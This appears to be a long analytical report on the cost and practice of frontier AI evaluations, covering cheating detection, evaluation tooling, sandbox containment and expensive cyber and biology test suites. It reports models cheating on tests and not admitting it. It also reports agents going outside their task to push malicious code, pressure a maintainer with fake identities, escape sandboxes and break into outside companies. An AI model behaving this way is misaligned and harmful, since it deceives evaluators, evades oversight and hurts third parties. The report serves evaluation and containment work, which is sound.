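AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations. AISI defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by breaking the task's rules or going outside its scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Every model AISI tested for this behaviour sometimes tried to cheat without being prompted. The Decoder gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates count attempts, and AISI knows of no successful cheating that went undetected in its published results. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the automated monitor that produced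 them may miss cases.

A few successes from undetected cheating can greatly change a result. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of about 11.3 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol when it scored cheating attempts as failures, its normal practice. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose above 270 hours. The 95% confidence interval for the lower estimate runs from 5 to 40 hours, and the higher estimate is far beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably. More computing would not have narrowed the gap between the estimates, because it depends on how people judge particular runs.

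AISI reviews transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation it publishes, because it cannot rely on models to report their own cheating. When it tried the much quicker method of asking models whether they had cheated, the models did not consistently admit it, and described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. AISI says the manual review slows down its results, and worries that evaluators under pressure to keep up with fast releases will find it hard to do properly.

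If 12% of METR's 1,000 runs needed review, and two people each spent half an hour on every one, the reading would take 120 hours and, at $100 an hour, cost $12,000. The 12% comes from AISI's tests, and METR's share could be quite different. METR believes the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so careless wording may also add to the reviewers' work.

Reviewers can rarely read every transcript. In one set of AISI results, many of the 6,390 transcripts contained more than 10,000 words. If that were the average, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 4,260 hours, or more than two years of full-time work, to read them all.

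CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre within NIST, reached the same conclusion about its own transcripts. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how it had a panel of language models read the transcripts first. Each model gets the transcript, the intended solution, and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples. It reports any cheating it finds with a confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counts a detection when the panel's average is at least 5.

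This kind of review takes little compute. In the earlier example of a 100-step run, the agent processed 10.1 million tokens, but the transcript held only 200,000. Three reviewer models that each read it once would process 600,000 tokens, about 6% of the run's total. Writing the instructions and checking that the reviewers follow them takes more effort. AISI revised its monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on examples of cheating that people had already found.

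Simple tests require little of this work. A multiple-choice test without tools gives a model little opportunity to cheat, though Anthropic's misleading scores on BBQ show that somebody should still look at the answers.

### Shared software and its upkeep

Until recently, most evaluators built their own software for all this. In June 2026, AISI wrote that much of the infrastructure behind serious evaluation is invisible and rarely documented, and that every team builds it from scratch. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* describes teams rewriting extensive setup code for each new cyber benchmark.

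Some of this duplicated work can cost nearly as much as the compute. Before Kapoor and colleagues built a common harness, setting up a single benchmark could take one person a week. Had all nine benchmarks taken that long, the labour would have cost $36,000 at $100 an hour, compared with the $40,000 they spent on runs. Their harness cut setup to hours. It also cut the running time from weeks to hours by spreading the runs over hundreds of virtual machines. They call spreading the runs a significant engineering project in its own right, but don't say what it cost.

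The most widely shared tool is Inspect, which AISI released as open source in May 2024. It runs multi-step tests, scores them and keeps detailed logs in a common format. A companion collection, Inspect Evals, offers more than 200 ready-made tests. Evaluators who adopt Inspect no longer have to write a framework, but they do have to adapt their existing tests to it and keep up with changes to software that somebody else controls.

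Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* discusses this trade-off. Apollo, an outside evaluator, already had its own tailored framework and had run tens of thousands of samples on it. It thought that moving its tests might take weeks and would introduce new bugs, and that new features might arrive more slowly when it had to request them. After a three-month trial it switched anyway, partly because it expected Inspect to supply features, such as secure sandboxes, that by its own estimate would have taken months to build.

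METR also moved to Inspect, from Vivaria, a platform it had built in 2023, and had to show that the switch had not changed its results. It compared five models on the old tasks under both systems. At METR's usual six runs per task, the Inspect half of the comparison would have required about 5,100 runs. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under Vivaria, perhaps because its scaffold suited them better, but the differences in time horizon were small compared with the uncertainty. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

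Inspect doesn't supply the machines to run evaluations on, so METR built Hawk, which it released as open-source software in 2026. According to METR's *Inspect Hawk*, the user lists the tasks, agents and models in one file, and Hawk runs every combination on Amazon's cloud. Hawk restricts who can use each model, which helps with unreleased ones. It also lets reviewers change scores in bulk and records every edit. These functions automate much of the manual work in METR's access and re-scoring steps.

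In exchange, somebody has to run Hawk. According to METR's *Deploying Hawk on AWS*, a standard installation creates about 460 cloud resources. The first installation typically takes 30 to 45 minutes, but a new Amazon customer may wait days for permission to use enough processors. Several components keep running when nobody is testing anything, which presumably costs money. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that at least one government unit uses Hawk, and that METR has moved some of its strongest infrastructure contractors into full-time jobs.

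To help with reading transcripts, AISI worked with the software group Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, which can search thousands of them in parallel. NIST says that CAISI also helped shape its features. An evaluator writes a "scanner" for each thing they want to find, such as refusals or attempts to use a tool that isn't there. This removes much of the first reading, but AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* recommends checking every scanner against correct answers before relying on it. For questions of judgement, such as whether an output was harmful, several people may have to label the same examples. In October 2026, AISI introduced another open-source tool, Transect, for the stage after scanning. It helps a reviewer follow what an agent did and choose which parts to examine closely. The reviewer still has to check Transect's interpretation against the transcript.

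AISI's Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, describes how these pieces fit together. It covers the testing framework, isolation of risky runs, connections to model providers, the researchers' working platform and the computing needed to host very large models. AISI spent two years building its own version. The Playbook can spare another organisation much of the design work, and its links to the code AISI has open-sourced can spare it some of the coding. The organisation still needs engineers to install and maintain what it adopts.

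None of this has yet cut METR's evaluation to one day. METR published its estimate of one to two weeks after it had moved to Inspect, and says it is still working to make the process faster.

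## Containment: when the test environment has to be rebuilt

A sandbox that was safe enough for last year's models may not be safe enough for this year's, even if nobody has changed it, because its safety depends on what the agent inside can do. In the illustrative budget, an unsafe sandbox raised the cost of a re-run from $10,000 to $50,000. In July 2026, AISI and OpenAI each discovered this kind of problem only after their agents had acted against real people or companies.

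### What a sandbox has to do

When an agent calls a tool, such as a command line, the evaluator's software executes the command inside the sandbox and returns the output. The model usually runs somewhere else, often on the developer's servers. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, released in August 2025 alongside a set of sandboxing tools, explains that sandboxes are needed because an agent that can execute any code could put critical systems at risk during a test.

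The sandbox must keep the agent away from the evaluator's other systems and everyone else's. It should also keep the agent from learning things that could spoil the result, such as who is testing it. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sandbox on its research platform. AISI had taken some countermeasures, but without leaving the sandbox, OpenClaw still worked out whose platform it was on, who one of the human operators was, and when some of AISI's research had taken place.

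Evaluators can isolate an agent to different degrees. A container gives the agent its own files and processes but shares the core of the host machine's operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes it a stronger barrier but takes more memory and setup. For the riskiest tests, evaluators can use separate physical machines. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench, from March 2026, measures whether agents can break out of containers, so it can give evaluators some evidence about a particular model before they rely on a container to hold it.

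None of these barriers limits what an agent does over an open internet connection, so the evaluator has to control that activity separately.

### Why realistic tests are harder to contain

To learn how much damage an attacker could do with a model, an evaluator has to give the model roughly what an attacker would have. Containing the model takes more work as the test becomes more realistic.

| Condition | What the test gains | What containment then needs |
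|---|---|---|
| Internet access | The agent can look things up and download tools | Limits on where it can connect and what it can send |
| Tools and permission to run code | The agent can carry out an attack instead of describing one | An isolated machine, and passwords that open nothing else |
| Disabled safeguards | Refusals and filters no longer hide what the model can do | Controls outside the model to replace the missing filters |

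Giving an unfiltered agent both tools and a network connection is riskier than any of these conditions alone. An unfiltered agent can do little harm beyond its own sandbox if it has no network connection. Once it has a connection and tools, the only technical barrier left is whatever the evaluator has built.

### A routine evaluation at AISI

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) concerns what the institute called a "routine cyber evaluation", which compared an existing cyber range with a new one. Seven models made 122 runs in total, and in each run the agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. Ranges are expensive to build, but both were already built, so the remaining work must have seemed to be running the models and reviewing the results.

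AISI kept the agents in virtual machines, separate from its other systems, and no agent tried to break out. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. Both choices were standard in its cyber testing at the time.

AISI did not anticipate that agents would use the internet to target real people. It had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models, and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It also did not tell the agents to avoid this behaviour, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed the instruction.

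On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers from one of the testing systems. Within minutes, the evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity, and soon found that it had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. AISI treated this as a security incident, halted the related evaluations and cut off its own staff's access to the strongest models. Within an hour of the alert, it had terminated every run and isolated the relevant machines. The behaviour had started on Saturday 25 July and gone unnoticed for three days.

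AISI then reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in their combined 44 runs. In the most serious case, the agent created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm from these actions, but says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

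The incident also damaged the measurement. In a number of runs, AISI had misconfigured the prompt so that the agent wrongly concluded it had to go beyond its scope to solve the task. Those runs were poor evidence about the ranges, regardless of what the agents did online. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used them, so not all the runs were independent. A clean comparison of the two ranges would presumably require repeating at least the affected runs.

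A small pilot could easily have missed the problem. If an agent has a 1% chance of doing something like this in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no such event in ten pilot runs is 90% (0.99¹⁰). In 122 runs, the chance of seeing at least one is 71% (1 − 0.99¹²²).

### What AISI rebuilt

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and committed to three changes before resuming them. Its 1 October update, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), reports that AISI had made all three and could resume most of its evaluation activity.

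The first change was tighter control of internet access. AISI already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations and set out to add them to its cyber ranges. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas before it was on by default. The second change was real-time monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. AISI's general monitoring had detected the incident only after it happened.

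The third change was to evaluation design. AISI now wants its designers to assume that a capable model may try to exceed its remit, and to limit in advance how far it could get. It also promised extra checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. This is ordinary quality control, but a faulty task can now create a security risk as well as an inaccurate score.

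The work was still unfinished in October. AISI described the changes as the first phase of a continuing effort, and only "most" evaluation activity had resumed. In August, AISI had also begun auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed.

About nine weeks passed between the alert and the update. A plan for a routine evaluation would not have included such a long pause, though the delay to any particular evaluation depends on when AISI had meant to run it. AISI says that "multiple AISI teams" worked on the rebuild, with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The incident is good evidence of unplanned work and a long interruption, but AISI's description is too general to estimate an overrun in money or staff hours.

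Besides rebuilding the test environment, AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the targeted project, to remove what the agent had left behind, and contacted the other people affected. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes a 35-page technical report on the incident. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a separate investigation of why the model behaved as it did, had to use simulated replications of the original evaluation.

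### Similar failures at OpenAI and Anthropic

AISI emphasises that its agents did not escape, since AISI had opened the internet connection itself. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations did escape their test environment, and broke into Hugging Face, the AI platform.

OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's account of an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure. The intrusion involved unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. When Hugging Face published the account, it was still working out whether any customer or partner data had been affected. According to reports collected by the AI Incident Database, an agent compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, and OpenAI acknowledged break-ins to multiple third-party accounts and services.

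The budget formula in the first section leaves out these costs. Hugging Face had to detect, investigate and disclose an intrusion that came from OpenAI's evaluation, and the cost of that work would not appear in OpenAI's evaluation budget unless OpenAI paid it. Even an evaluator who plans to isolate agents completely needs money to check that the isolation works and to respond if it doesn't.

Finding out what went wrong can be a large project in itself. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cyber evaluations that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet.

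Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It later noticed that the scan had missed some runs with internet access, which contained the fourth case. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

Anthropic had to expand a review, rather than a test, because its smaller scan could not rule out further cases. If Claude's review cost one cent per transcript, a modest price invented for illustration, the second pass would have cost $92,000. Without the first pass to narrow the search, it would have cost $4.8 million.

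An engineer might have prevented this fault with very little work by testing, before the main runs, whether the sandbox could reach an outside address. AI can help with such checks too. In July 2026, AISI's engineers reported using frontier models to look for misconfigurations in the institute's own research platform.

### What a plan now has to include

Governments have since begun to set out what containment should involve. On 16 October, US agencies led by the National Security Agency and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, released voluntary guidance. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes during model tests. Australia followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), which covers higher-risk tests, such as those where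 agents can run code or use credentials, or where the evaluator has weakened or disabled safeguards.

The evaluator starts with a threat model, an analysis of how an agent could misuse the tools, permissions and connections it will have, and can then choose a level of isolation based on it. AISI's guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation. This avoids setting up virtual machines and network filters for a test that needs neither.

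To limit network access, an evaluator can block all connections by default and permit only those the task requires, or keep local copies of the tools an agent is likely to download. Somebody has to maintain the list of permitted connections and the local copies, because new tasks need new tools and a missing tool can make an agent fail a task it could otherwise complete. The Australian guidance also recommends narrow permissions and short-lived credentials that the evaluator can quickly revoke.

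The compute needed for live monitoring depends mainly on how often the monitor rereads old material. In the earlier example of a 100-step run, a monitor that reads only the new text at each step processes about 2% as many tokens as the agent. If it rereads the whole transcript after every tenth step, to catch a plan that develops slowly, the share rises to 11%. If it rereads everything after every step, it processes as many tokens as the agent.

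Somebody also has to respond to the alarms. The behaviour in AISI's evaluation went on from a Saturday to a Tuesday. Keeping one person on duty throughout those four days would take 96 hours and cost $9,600 at $100 an hour, nearly as much as the whole illustrative re-run. An evaluator could instead have the monitor stop suspicious runs automatically, but false alarms would ruin some valid runs. The evaluator could also run risky tests only in working hours, which would lengthen the schedule.

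Evaluators need to rehearse stopping a run before the evaluation starts, which is why the Australian guidance recommends testing emergency shutdown procedures. They also need an incident plan that settles who can halt the work, who preserves the logs and who contacts the people affected. Writing the plan costs little, but carrying it out may be expensive, so a budget for risky tests should include a reserve.

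Telling the agent what it may not do takes almost no effort and is worth including, but the Australian guidance advises against relying solely on prompts or on safeguards built into the model. Simulations by Järviniemi and colleagues support this advice. Mythos 5 frequently attacked people in them, even in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

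### Does stricter isolation make the test less realistic?

Containment can lead an evaluator to conclude that a model is safer than it is. An agent may fail a task because it can't download a tool or look up a technical detail, but someone misusing the same model wouldn't face that restriction.

How much realism a test loses without an open internet connection depends on what the agent needed the internet for. AISI said it wanted agents to be able to download tools, and an evaluator can supply most tools without an open connection. AISI also already used fine-grained controls in every other evaluation, which suggests that they are compatible with useful tests. Open-ended research is harder to support without an open connection, since a stored copy of part of the web will lack some pages and go out of date.

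Simulation has worked fairly well for studying how a model behaves, as opposed to what it can do. In the replications by Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 again tried to attack people outside its task, and other companies' models gave similar results. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

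A model may behave worse in a simulation because it knows that nobody will get hurt. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. But it had reasoned the same way during the original incident, when the targets were real, so an open internet connection evidently did not convince it that the situation was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

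A more serious limitation of simulation is that the designers have to think of what to simulate, so a closed environment can't reveal an attack on something they left out. AISI knew to include software maintainers because an agent had already targeted a real one.

An evaluator can estimate part of the performance lost to restricted internet access by running an older, less capable model on the same tasks with open and restricted access. At $5 a run, 100 tasks with five repeats under each condition would cost $5,000. The result might not carry over to newer models, which may make better use of the internet, just as they make better use of large token budgets. Changing the network rules also makes new scores hard to compare with earlier ones, unless the evaluator re-runs some older models under the new rules.

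AISI (2026) put containment first, writing in its follow-up of 23 October that evaluation environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. When a capability test needs access that the evaluator can't yet contain, the remaining option is to run it with less access and report the score as a lower bound, as with a run that ran out of tokens.

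## Tasks and experts: why tests must be replaced

Even with working software and a secure sandbox, an evaluator needs tasks that the newest models sometimes fail. Writing those tasks and timing experts on them can cost far more than running a model on them. Within months, some recent tests could no longer distinguish between the best models.

### How METR built its task suite

METR's first time-horizon results came from 170 tasks in three collections. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes them in detail.

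| Collection | Tasks | Human time per task | Who set the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single steps in software work) | 66 | 1–30 seconds | METR's own staff |
| HCAST (software, machine learning and cybersecurity) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside professionals |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 7 | 8 hours | Outside professionals |

A typical task consists of instructions, some starting files, and code that scores the result. METR checked that every task was possible by having a person complete it at least once. It wrote 71 tasks for SWAA without running any model on them, so that the models' strengths and weaknesses would not influence the choice of tasks. It then dropped five that more than one person had failed.

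The human baseline took much more work. METR's contractors, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, worked in the same environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens and audio so reviewers could check for cheating, such as using forbidden AI tools. It paid bonuses for success and for finishing faster than other contractors.

People made over 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours. The 249 attempts at SWAA tasks would account for only about two of those hours even at 30 seconds each, so the other 558 attempts averaged about 4.5 hours. Only 286 of those 558 succeeded, or 51%. An appendix counts the same 286 successes among about 460 attempts at HCAST alone, which would make the success rate 62%. METR paid for nearly nine hours of work for each of these successes.

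At the $100 an hour used earlier, 2,529 hours cost about $253,000, or roughly $3,000 for each of the 82 longer tasks with a human baseline. At $150 an hour, the rate METR later used to value skilled machine-learning work, the total is about $380,000. Neither figure includes bonuses or the cost of writing the tasks.

METR keeps most of the tasks private, because a model that had trained on them, even by accident, would score too well. Privacy adds to the cost of the human baseline. Ghanem (2025) points out in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that public capture-the-flag challenges come with a free baseline, since many people have already competed in them, but competitors also publish their solutions. When AISI commissions its own challenges, it has to find people to attempt them.

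Private tasks can still leak some information. *How to game the METR plot*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the topic of each METR task is public. A developer could raise its model's time horizon by training on those topics, perhaps without meaning to.

### How human times become a difficulty rating

METR rates an HCAST task by the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the rating is two hours (√(1 × 4)). Times vary by large factors, and this average predicts the models' results better than the ordinary mean.

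RE-Bench works differently because its tasks have no natural end. Contractors had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an agent passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. The contractors could use AI tools, so the pass mark may be somewhat higher than it would be for people working without AI.

METR then fits a curve to each agent's results:

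p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the task's human time, and *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the part in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%. If β is 1 and the logarithms are natural, a task four times as long as the horizon has a 20% chance of success.

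The ratings for long tasks are the least reliable. Often, fewer than half of the attempts at a long task succeeded, and counting only the successes favours people who happened to be quick. METR's pay scheme also encouraged contractors to guess or give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more. If METR calculated a horizon for its contractors as it does for models, it would be about 1.5 hours, although they could be paid for up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5-hour figure artificially low.

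### Why a longer task costs more than its length suggests

The cost of a baseline for one task is roughly

cost = n × w × L / q

where *n* is the number of successful attempts the evaluator wants, *w* is the hourly wage, *L* is the length of an attempt in hours, and *q* is the share of attempts that succeed. Making *L* ten times as long multiplies the cost by ten if nothing else changes. If fewer people succeed at the longer task, the cost rises further.

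Suppose an evaluator pays experts $100 an hour and wants three successful attempts at each task. A two-hour task with an 80% success rate costs $750 on average. A 20-hour task with a 40% success rate costs $15,000, 20 times as much.

The formula assumes that failed attempts last as long as successful ones. If people who fail stop after a quarter of the time a success takes, the short task costs about $640 and the long one about $8,250, or about 13 times as much. The difference would be ten times only if people succeeded at the long task as often as at the short one.

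Long tasks also take more calendar time. An evaluator can repeat a failed two-hour attempt the same afternoon, but a failed 40-hour attempt uses up a working week. Few professionals with other jobs can spare a week, so the hourly rate may have to rise too.

### The 16-hour limit

Models have quickly outgrown METR's tasks. The best model in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, cites 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR added to its results page in December 2025. On 8 May 2026, only four months after adding 73 tasks to the suite, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to the page, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

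Despite the notice, METR can still use the suite to measure any model with a shorter horizon, which includes many small and older ones. But the suite has few tasks of the length at which a frontier model's curve crosses 50%. If it had only five tasks longer than 16 hours, one extra success would raise the success rate on them by 20 percentage points. Even in the range of one to four hours, where the best models' horizons were in 2025, the suite had only 14 tasks, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

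The cost formula gives a rough price for raising the limit. Suppose METR wanted 15 new tasks of 40 hours each, with three successful attempts at each, a 40% success rate and a wage of $100 an hour. The baseline would cost $450,000, or about $250,000 if failed attempts stopped after 10 hours. Even the lower figure is about as much as the entire original baseline cost.

If the new tasks let METR measure horizons up to 40 hours, they would cover about 1.3 more doublings. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, and of 143 days for 2024 models. The new tasks would stay useful at the frontier for about nine months at the first rate and about six at the second. METR would then be spending between $28,000 and $75,000 on baselines for each month of use, which would reflect growth in scope rather than a cost overrun.

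### What METR has tried instead

The cheapest alternative is to ask experts how long a task would take instead of paying them to do it. METR already did this for 21 of the HCAST tasks in its 2025 paper, using evidence such as how long similar tasks and less formal test runs took.

Such estimates depend heavily on who the evaluator imagines doing the task. When METR gave contractors some real problems from its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One problem took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. The contractors had never seen the code, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean they were less skilled.

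Estimated times can change the apparent speed of AI progress. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair problems, annotators estimated how long each problem would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. From these estimates, METR calculated a doubling time of about 70 days, about half the 143 days it found on its own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the annotators underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which would make the doubling time too short.

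METR has also looked at open-ended challenges, which have no pass mark for a model to exceed. In April 2026, METR classified human and agent contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The human baseline is nearly free because the contestants have already done the work and the records are public.

METR (2026) then used the contest to compare agents with people by money spent. It defined an agent's "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which people and the agent would make equal progress. Below that budget the agent is the better buy, and above it people are. In symbols, the horizon is the largest *x* for which

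s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

where s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the improvements that the agent and people achieve with *x* dollars.

METR interviewed two prolific contestants to estimate how much it costs people to improve the record. Their answers implied about 16 hours of work for each 1% improvement, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500. An agent with a horizon of $3,000 therefore improves the record by about 1.2% before people become the better investment.

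METR estimated horizons between $0 and about $3,000 from six long agent runs. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR re-tested the final programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but these were small compared with the human effort so far, which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* puts at an estimated $250,000. METR didn't test the newest models, so these horizons are weak evidence of what frontier models can do now.

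Two interviews are much cheaper than hundreds of paid attempts, but the resulting estimate of human cost is very uncertain. METR argues that comparisons between models should still hold if the estimate is wrong, because the error would affect every model's horizon in a similar way. Running the agents was not especially cheap, since METR gave them continuous access to four servers with high-end graphics processors. Experiments made up around 70–90% of the cost of most runs.

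The method also works only for problems where progress is steady and cheap to check, and where somebody knows what people spent to achieve it. The NanoGPT contest meets most of these conditions, but no public contest records how much human work a biological weapon takes. There is also no expenditure horizon once an agent beats people at every budget. In that case, METR suggests reporting how many times more it would cost for a person to reach the same score.

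### The monthly cost of a biology test

In biology, evaluators have relied heavily on question sets written by experts. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology laboratories, cost about $0.4 million to develop. LAB-Bench, a broader test of skills used in biology research, cost $2.9 million. Both are of the same order as the $1.9 million spent on the Active Site laboratory trial.

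A test's development cost matters little if the test works for years, but METR observes that models seem to beat most benchmarks within months. The table divides each development cost by several possible useful lives because there is no agreed date when either test stopped being useful.

| Useful life | Virology Capabilities Test, per month | LAB-Bench, per month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $133,000 | $967,000 |
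| 6 months | $67,000 | $483,000 |
| 12 months | $33,000 | $242,000 |
| 24 months | $17,000 | $121,000 |

How long a test stays useful depends on what the evaluator wants to learn. Companies used to cite below-expert scores as evidence that a model posed little biological risk. They could no longer make that argument after early 2025, when o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a high score doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, because answering questions is different from helping a novice succeed in a laboratory.

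The same questions can still show, at almost no further cost, whether a small or openly available model has reached expert level.

### From hidden flags to simulated networks

Cyber tests have changed more than biology tests, and the gap between what they cost to build and what they cost to run is now very wide. AISI began in 2023 with capture-the-flag tasks, some adapted from public competitions and some commissioned.

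By February 2025, AISI was moving most of its commissioning to cyber ranges. Ghanem, who worked on them, said that a typical capture-the-flag task runs on a few Linux containers that can all reach one another. An attacker on a company network faces Windows machines, firewalls between departments and monitoring software, and must work out which of many leads to follow. Adding all this to an existing task would take so much work that AISI preferred to build new tasks from scratch.

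AISI looked for ready-made ranges, but none quite fitted. Many were built to train people and tested one weakness at a time, while others suited older kinds of AI. Software can generate ranges automatically, but it struggles to produce a coherent network in which, for example, a document on one machine contains a clue about another. The people who can build realistic ranges are mostly busy defending real networks.

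One of the resulting ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI estimated, rather than measured, the roughly 20 hours a human would need to complete it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, and AISI has since built harder ones.

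### Five months to build, $168 to solve

Zero Energy, the hardest of these ranges, simulates the network of a fictional research company. It has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Constantin reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) that the range took five months to design, build and secure.

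AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Each agent had to take control of the company's research systems, starting from a machine with network access but no login details.

| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost to solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
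| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The 50-million-token limit from AISI's earlier research would have ended at least half of these runs before the model succeeded.

If two people had worked full-time on the range for five months at $100 an hour, their labour would have cost about $173,000. The real team may have been larger. Twelve runs at $168 each cost about $2,000, so even by this modest guess, building the range cost more than 80 times as much as testing GPT-6.2 Astra on it.

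Some coverage contrasted the five months with the model's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, and doesn't show how long human attackers would need. The comparison is still the right one for a budget, because AISI has to pay for both.

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." This is good evidence that AISI misjudged the range's useful life, but not that the range cost more than planned. The range is still useful because it clearly separates GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, from the two newer models, and AISI plans to test other developers' models on it. Spread over ten models, the illustrative $173,000 comes to $17,300 each.

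### A setup error that the design review missed

A misconfigured router gave the agents more access than AISI intended. They could fake connections that seemed to come from inside the network, and so reach protected services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In effect, they started with a foothold in the network. The result is therefore strong evidence that the models can take over a hardened network from that position, but much weaker evidence that they can break in from outside.

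AISI had modelled the likely threats, and experts had reviewed the security design. But to catch a router that doesn't behave as the design specifies, somebody also has to test the finished network, for instance by trying to reach every protected service from the agent's starting machine.

The lack of a planted route makes this kind of error harder to notice. When a range has one, a reviewer can compare each successful run with it and investigate any that differ. In Zero Energy every successful path was unplanned, so an unintended shortcut looked much like a clever attack. The designer of such a range also can't be sure beforehand that anyone can solve it, whereas METR had a person complete each of its tasks. If all three models had failed, AISI would have had trouble telling whether the range was very hard or impossible.

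AI models could do some of the checking cheaply. AISI's engineers used frontier models to look for faults in the institute's research platform, and one model found a five-step attack for under £150 in tokens. AISI says routine review would have been unlikely to find it, and that the whole project used less than £1,000 in tokens. Such a search would add little to the cost of a range that takes five months to build.

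AISI's next version will separately test starting from outside and starting with an existing foothold. If runs cost about the same as before, 12 from each position would cost roughly $4,000 in tokens. The error is therefore cheap to correct, but it affected what AISI could conclude from its first results.

The range's infrastructure also limited its realism. AISI had to turn off a group of Windows protections, including one that guards stored login details, because they didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. AISI had chosen this setup for its ranges because it supports Windows and gives close control over the network.

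### The price of a harder cyber test

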